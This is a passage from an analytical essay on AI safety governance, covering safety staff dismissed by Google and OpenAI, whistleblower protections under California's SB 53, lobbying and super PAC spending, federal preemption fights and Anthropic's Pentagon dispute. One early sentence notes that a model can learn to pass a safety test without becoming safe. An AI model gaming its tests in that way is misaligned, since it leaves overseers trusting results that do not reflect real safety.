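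Critics reply that a respected safety researcher gives a company credibility, including with legislators, regardless of what she achieves there. Some engineers told Widder and Nafus in interviews that they saw responsible AI as a way to win customers.

Another objection is that a safety specialist may do only what her company would have paid for anyway. Suppose customers and regulators have forced a company to fill ten safety posts. If she takes one of them, her contribution is the difference between her work and the next candidate's, which may be small. She adds more if she works on something the company would otherwise neglect, such as the three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to progress slowly. But a company also has the least reason to hire her in those areas.

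Some worried employees stay in their jobs because they think a replacement might be less careful. A model can learn to pass a safety test without becoming safe. An employee who mainly wants a good score may stop once it passes, while someone who fears the underlying danger is more likely to keep looking for problems. This argument for staying is strong in jobs that need judgment but weaker in routine work, where a competent person with no particular fear of AI would do just as well.

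A more radical criticism is that fixing small, visible failures removes the warnings that might push governments to act. Incidents can change what companies do, as when OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. But nobody can choose how large the next accident will be, and acting on this criticism would mean leaving faults in place that may injure someone. The criticism is a better reason to spend some effort on law and public policy than to do safety work badly.

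Much depends on the job. Before accepting one, a candidate could ask whether she would see other teams' test results and whether she could take a concern to the board. She could also ask for an example of a launch that a safety specialist delayed, and ask whether that person was later promoted.

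## Safety staff dismissed by Google and OpenAI

Some employees who worked on AI risks at Google and OpenAI have lost their jobs and say the company was punishing them for that work. The companies give other reasons, usually that the person mishandled confidential information. These disputes can harm safety governance even when the company is right, because colleagues who cannot tell why someone lost their job may keep their own concerns to themselves.

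### Google, 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with outside academics. It argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training text, and could mislead people by writing fluently without understanding anything. Google already used such a model in its search engine.

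Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to a group of colleagues. On 2 December 2020 Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email to colleagues were not what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

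Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. He also said Gebru and her co-authors had allowed one day for a review that needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google had often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had shaken people's trust.

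Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts may be accurate, since an employee can easily break her employer's rules on handling information while gathering evidence against it.

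Outsiders can judge part of Gebru's case because the main emails leaked and the paper came out in March 2021. Mitchell's case depends on what was in the files, so outsiders cannot judge it.

### OpenAI, April 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, described his dismissal in a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sending it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and security and his team's loyalty.

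OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He says the leak concerned a document about safety planning, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also says OpenAI told him that it had dismissed him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the memo. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

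The memo and the shared document raise separate questions. A company can reasonably forbid staff to share its plans with outsiders without permission, and Aschenbrenner, who feared espionage, would presumably see the reason for such a rule. Punishing someone for warning the board is much harder to defend, because directors depend on such warnings. But only Aschenbrenner has described the conversation in which OpenAI supposedly connected the memo and the document.

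### OpenAI, October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July security incident involving Hugging Face, which the evaluator METR was examining from outside. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

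Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, which may make the models perform somewhat worse. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. All three worked on measures that could slow OpenAI down or restrict what it could do, but this alone is weak evidence of why it dismissed them.

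Each of them described a different explanation from the company, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest account:

| Employee | Reason the employee reports | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, and the reason was a pretext |
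| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for work, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it |

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the recipients as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the press or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

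Most of the letter was about what OpenAI should do next. It asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with their counterparts elsewhere. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end METR's work or restrict its access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so it has not ended METR's work.

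OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

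Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives gave more detail in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, which had joined METR's investigation, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they delete the record that would show whether a conversation stayed within the rules.

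The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July incident. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, launch dates weakened a safeguard, but that does not show why OpenAI dismissed anyone.

### The effect on colleagues

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted and useful conduct because they fear punishment. Unexplained dismissals are especially likely to cause one, because colleagues cannot tell which conduct is punishable and so avoid anything that might be.

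Suppose an OpenAI employee has $500,000 in unvested shares and wants to send a test result to an approved evaluator. If she thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that sending it will get her fired, her expected loss is $50. If a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate to one in 100, her expected loss rises to $5,000. She may then withhold the result or ask for written permission. Asking is sensible when the material is secret, but if staff ask about everything, the company controls what its evaluators learn.

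The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang said she was hearing that staff were being told vague rumours to discredit the three. The researchers have an interest in making these claims, as OpenAI's managers do in denying them. The evidence about Google is somewhat better, because responsible-AI staff interviewed for the 2023 study by Ali and colleagues cited Gebru's departure as a warning. Some of them worked at other companies, so a dismissal can apparently discourage people the employer has no power over.

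OpenAI could check whether its staff had become more cautious by comparing how often they raised concerns and contacted evaluators before and after October. A fall would be hard to interpret, since some of the earlier contact may have broken the rules. An anonymous survey by an outside body would help show whether staff had stopped leaking information or stopped raising concerns.

### Why outsiders cannot settle these cases

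AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the 2026 case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such information would be useful to someone trying to steal a model's weights, even if an employee had shared it outside the company with good intentions. A full public explanation of the dismissals could also reveal the material OpenAI wanted to protect, or invade the privacy of the people it had dismissed.

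The same secrecy protects an employer that has behaved badly. The company can announce that someone broke policy without saying how, and former employees who release documents to defend themselves may commit the offence the company accuses them of. Careful outsiders therefore tend to withhold judgment, and the company's decision stands.

People who raise safety concerns may also break information rules more often than their colleagues, because they collect evidence, consult outside experts and write to people above their managers. A company could therefore enforce its rules fairly and still dismiss an unusual number of critics. It could also ignore small breaches until a critic commits one. The public evidence is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, investigators would have to determine whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who did the same things but never raised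 a concern.

The investigators would need the messages and documents, the policies in force at the time, and any instructions to Korbak about what METR could see. METR and Redwood might be able to supply copies that OpenAI lacked, though neither could restore a message that had disappeared from both phones. Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because the IT department's records should show when she asked for her access to the mailbox to be removed, and the mail server's logs should show when she last opened it.

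They would then need to know what prompted the investigation, who ordered it, and what the managers involved wrote to each other beforehand. An inquiry that OpenAI began after a security alert would look different from one that began after a researcher annoyed an executive.

Records of how OpenAI treated other employees who committed similar breaches would be the most informative. Suppose there were 40 such employees over two years, and five of them had raised safety concerns. If OpenAI dismissed three of the five but only one of the other 35, its rules alone would not easily explain the difference. If it dismissed nearly all 40, the claim of a pretext would look weak. Gebru's colleagues made this kind of comparison when they pointed to other papers that Google had approved at short notice.

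Investigators could see all this under a duty of confidentiality and publish only their conclusions and reasons. They would have to be chosen by someone other than the managers involved, and they would need enough time. Nolan notes that METR and Redwood had six days inside OpenAI for their own inquiry, which critics thought too short. The House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer, but a court or a state attorney general can demand documents.

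### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives whistleblowers some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report breaches of its requirements. But only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

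To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

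Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees. These protections don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

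The definition of a covered employee reinforces the narrow remits described in the previous section. A tester who reports a dangerous model is probably protected, but an engineer in another department who reports the same danger may not be unless she can point to a breach of the law.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations internally, to regulators, to the Justice Department or to Congress (PolicySoup, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Senators and representatives from both parties introduced it in May 2025, but it was still in committee in July 2026. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House version, included a section on AI whistleblowers in a broader draft bill in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). *The AI Whistleblower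 Protection Act*, a policy analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), says the original bill already does most of what is needed but warns that it could leave out evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI law.

### Lessons from 30 earlier cases

Legal protection matters because retaliation is common, at least in well-known cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, and reporting harmed the person's career in 43 to 57 per cent. These figures are ranges because information was missing for some cases. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80 per cent eventually went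 to an outside party.

The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became known. Retaliation attracts publicity, so its true rate among all whistleblowers may well be lower. People who gave up after an internal warning, or never spoke, are missing. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but 30 cases cannot show which protections work.

They recommend a central office for AI whistleblowers that would:

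- pay them a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that US financial regulators pay
- protect them from retaliation
- accept anonymous reports
- have enough staff and money to investigate them
- publicise its work and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

Whistleblower rewards would offer little incentive under current AI law. The California Assembly analysis puts SB 53's maximum civil penalty at $1 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent of that would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. Anonymity also offers limited protection in a small team. If only a few people handled the material sent to METR, their managers could probably guess who had contacted a regulator.

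### Whether these protections would have applied

The table is written as if SB 53, the federal bill and the proposed office had existed throughout. Of the three, only SB 53 was actually in force during any of these cases, and only in 2026.

| Conduct | SB 53 | Federal bill | Whistleblower office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru's paper and email | No | Probably not | No, unless an AI rule had been broken |
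| Mitchell's search for evidence | No | Probably not | It could have advised her before she moved any files |
| Aschenbrenner's memo to the board | Perhaps | Probably | Yes, if he had also sent it there and AI rules covered security |
| Aschenbrenner's document for outside researchers | No | No | No |
| Korbak's and Balesni's contact with outside safety groups | No | No | No |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No | No | No |

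The harms in Gebru's paper were real but far from SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. Laws against workplace discrimination would probably have helped her and Mitchell more, since both had complained about how Google treated its staff.

Aschenbrenner's memo comes closest to protected conduct. The federal bill would cover security lapses that could let a foreign power obtain AI technology, which was the subject of his memo. Under SB 53, he could have argued that the definition of catastrophic risk includes how a company stores a model. He would also have needed to show that an alignment researcher was a covered employee and that the danger was specific and substantial. Even then, OpenAI could have defended the dismissal by citing the document he gave outsiders.

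The law gives the least protection to the disclosures most in dispute in 2026. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that Californian law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thinks it probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups, because any organisation can call itself one and a company cannot keep a secret if each employee may choose whom to trust with it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would have had a stronger legal position if they had reported a specific danger to the attorney general, though they say they were doing their jobs, not blowing the whistle.

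A narrower rule could protect what staff tell evaluators engaged by their company, as long as the company has set out in writing what they may discuss. Korbak or OpenAI could then have used those terms to show whether METR was entitled to the information he gave it.

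## AI companies and the laws written to bind them

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, was the state's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 required much less of developers, and they resisted it much less.

### Two Californian bills

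SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. If a violation caused or threatened harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

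Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It objected to a proposed state agency and to penalties before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. In August Wiener dropped the agency and restricted penalties in cases where nobody had yet been harmed. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill.

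The other large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, still opposed SB 1047 after the amendments. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. Meta argued that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

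In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that a smaller model could be just as dangerous. He also asked three academic and policy experts to help California develop a better approach. As a result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no side on any bill but recommended more public information from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and outside assessments.

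Wiener took up most of this in SB 53. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. One version of the bill also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

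| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Thought it probably worthwhile once amended | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
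| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| Google | Opposed it | Took no prominent public position, though a trade group it funds opposed the bill |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 |

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not mention SB 53 by name, OpenAI proposed treating a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law allows a limited version of this by letting state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's.

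### Why a company may back one law and fight another

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law costs these developers little and may help them. Suppose a company already spends $20 million a year on safety tests and reports. A law requiring every developer to do the same would cost it perhaps $1 million in extra paperwork, while a rival that has done no testing would have to spend $21 million. Such a law also eases the competitive pressure described in Armstrong's race model.

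Liability is much more expensive. Suppose the same company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and expects to pay for a tenth of it. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If a new law makes it pay for half, the expected cost rises to $50 million, and in the year of an accident the company would owe $5 billion, which it might not be able to insure against. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

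For the public, the extra $40 million is the point of the law, because it makes the company bear more of the externality. A careless rival with twice the risk would pay twice as much. A company can therefore have a sound financial reason to oppose a law that would make the rest of society better off.

SB 53 also leaves each developer to write its own standard. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. But the state can fine a company that publishes a framework and ignores it. Anthropic argued that without a legal duty to publish, developers would be more tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as competition grew, and its own later conduct makes that prediction look reasonable.

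Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is a partial exception to the pattern. It asked Wiener to make the bill rely more on consequences after an accident, so it was willing to accept some liability in exchange for less interference beforehand. OpenAI continued to oppose the bill after it was amended.

### The objections on their merits

Companies complain most often about having to follow different rules in different states. Bommasani and colleagues counted hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, and agreed that harmonising them is critical to keeping the burden down. For frontier models, the differences have so far been manageable. For example, New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives 15 days. A company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The complaint would be much stronger if one state required something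 that another prohibited, or if thirty states each wanted a different report.

The burden on small firms is a weaker objection to these two bills, since few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model or earn $500 million a year. But fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $2 million compliance cost is 2 per cent of a $100 million budget and 0.02 per cent of a $10 billion one. Meta's argument about downloadable models also has some merit, because a start-up that builds on a free model could suffer if the model's developer stopped releasing it for fear of liability.

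Europe had a similar argument over its AI Act. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Cédric O, a former minister and co-founder of the French developer Mistral, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023. France, which had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, joined Germany and Italy that year in opposing binding rules for them. O had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his estimate of the costs may still have been right.

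Competition with China is a serious argument against rules that delay a model for months, but a poor one against publishing a safety framework, which takes a tiny share of a frontier developer's budget. Political groups also use the argument loosely. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement, paid for by an AI industry group, that praised a congressional candidate for supporting technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI.

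The objection that standards are premature was strongest against SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing AI models is immature, and a developer sued after an accident could hardly have known beforehand which tests a court would consider reasonable. However, courts have often applied a reasonableness standard to new technologies, and they could have compared a developer's conduct with its own framework and its rivals' practice. Legislators can also deal with immature science by requiring disclosure first and deciding on limits later, which is roughly what California did, though they may then never set the limits.

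### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies also try to influence who writes the laws. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million. The sums spent on the 2026 elections were much larger.

Most of that money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*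 (Sataua, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, so the network's positions are not necessarily OpenAI's.

The Leading the Future network claims to have raised more than its filings show. NOTUS reported the network's claim of $125 million for the second half of 2025, a figure that includes affiliated nonprofit groups. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in filings with the Federal Election Commission. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

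In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to the Public First network of super PACs, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The nonprofit opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them.

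The two networks spent the most on a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed one of the candidates, Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act.

| Race | AI industry money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
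| South Carolina, Senate | An arm of Leading the Future and a group that promotes data centres spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on Jared Moskowitz, and Public First about $857,000 on his opponent | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
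| Colorado's 8th District | Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The industry gained little from Bores's defeat. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. Bores thought the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

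In November, Graham lost the competitive race on which the industry had spent the most. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Much of the groups' combined money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the count is weaker evidence about AI groups alone.

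These results do not measure voters' views of AI regulation very well. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use and have no opinion about safety frameworks.

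The losing groups may still have gained influence from their spending. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might earn the winner's goodwill. White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that cryptocurrency groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores may still hesitate to write a similar bill. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to make that threat again. Sam Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

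### The fight over a federal law

A federal law can override state laws, and much of the industry wants one that does. How strict that law is matters more than who enforces it. A strong national standard could improve on a patchwork of state rules, but a federal ban on state laws with nothing in their place would leave developers with mostly voluntary commitments.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that autumn to block enforcement, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California, which had passed more AI laws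 than any other state, had the most to lose, according to *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (The Markup, 2025).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to defend. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The lawsuits probably contributed, although Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original law and had supported a federal moratorium. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information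 Center, a civil liberties group, says the commission has no such power.

The parties in Congress have discussed overriding state AI laws in exchange for real federal powers. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws but also imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would have gone well beyond SB 53, and in some respects beyond SB 1047. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing.

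The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their earlier draft, in June, would have overridden state laws for three years. The current bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 already covers disclosure and incident reporting, but the legislators who took audits out of it might not be able to put them back if the bill passes.

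On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead. A state could keep a law that protected people more than the federal one, but federal law would override a weaker state law. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could still demand a report within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days. Companies would not get the single rulebook they have asked for, and courts would have to decide which of two differently designed laws protects people more.

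At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, and SB 53 remained in force. Democrats take over the House in January, which improves the prospects of a federal minimum standard. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### Self-interest and the price of favouring regulation

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was frightening people into passing laws that would hurt its competitors. The two Californian bills give this charge little support. Both exempted almost all start-ups from their main duties, so neither would have done much to keep new companies out. The competitors they covered were mostly large companies that could easily afford to comply. SB 1047 might have hurt Meta, whose free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells,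 but it would have helped OpenAI in the same way, and OpenAI opposed it.

It is easier to defend the narrower charge that AI companies were more favorable to bills that demanded less change from them. Anthropic fully endorsed the bill that required what it already did, but gave SB 1047 only qualified approval, after changes it had requested. Its rivals' opposition also weakened once the rules became easier to comply with. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but a company that sincerely believed in cautious, gradual regulation could have taken the same positions as Anthropic.

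Critics say OpenAI supports the idea of regulation but opposes specific proposals. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models, and the next year his company fought the most demanding state bill. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants strict federal rules. But its president has helped fund Leading the Future, a network whose call for a national standard is plainly also a call for weaker rules, and in its 2025 letter the company sought to limit state rules when Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

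Supporting regulation can also hurt a company. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulatory action. Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The danger from its safety positions is less remote than most, since the company is already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute may harm its reputation however the case ends, and may lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

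That dispute is about what Anthropic will sell, not which laws it supports, so it does not show how much backing SB 53 has hurt the company. Anthropic also benefits from its reputation for safety. But a company that only wanted to avoid trouble with Washington could have stayed quiet, let its trade groups object, and saved $20 million. A developer would give stronger evidence of sincerity by supporting a rule it does not yet meet. Supporting the audits that California dropped would be one test, and supporting a federal power to block releases would be a harder one.

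## When companies accepted a cost, and their proposals to slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made sacrifices in the name of safety. In 2026 Anthropic lost military business over two limits on the use of its models, OpenAI paused part of its training, and both gave access to outside evaluators. These decisions are evidence against the claim that incentives always override safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on what each company gave up, what it got in return and what made it act. The leaders of both companies have also proposed that all frontier developers slow down together, because each company would lose less that way than by slowing down alone.

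### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic kept its limits, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

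Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

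The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer needs some control over a model after selling it, to block dangerous requests or withdraw a faulty version. If a government treats that control as a danger, a company that keeps its safeguards may lose a large customer to a competitor that gives them up.

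The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The designation was more serious because it could also deter businesses that work for the military. But the dispute also brought Anthropic a great deal of favourable publicity, and Claude soon reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Recruitment may have benefited too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

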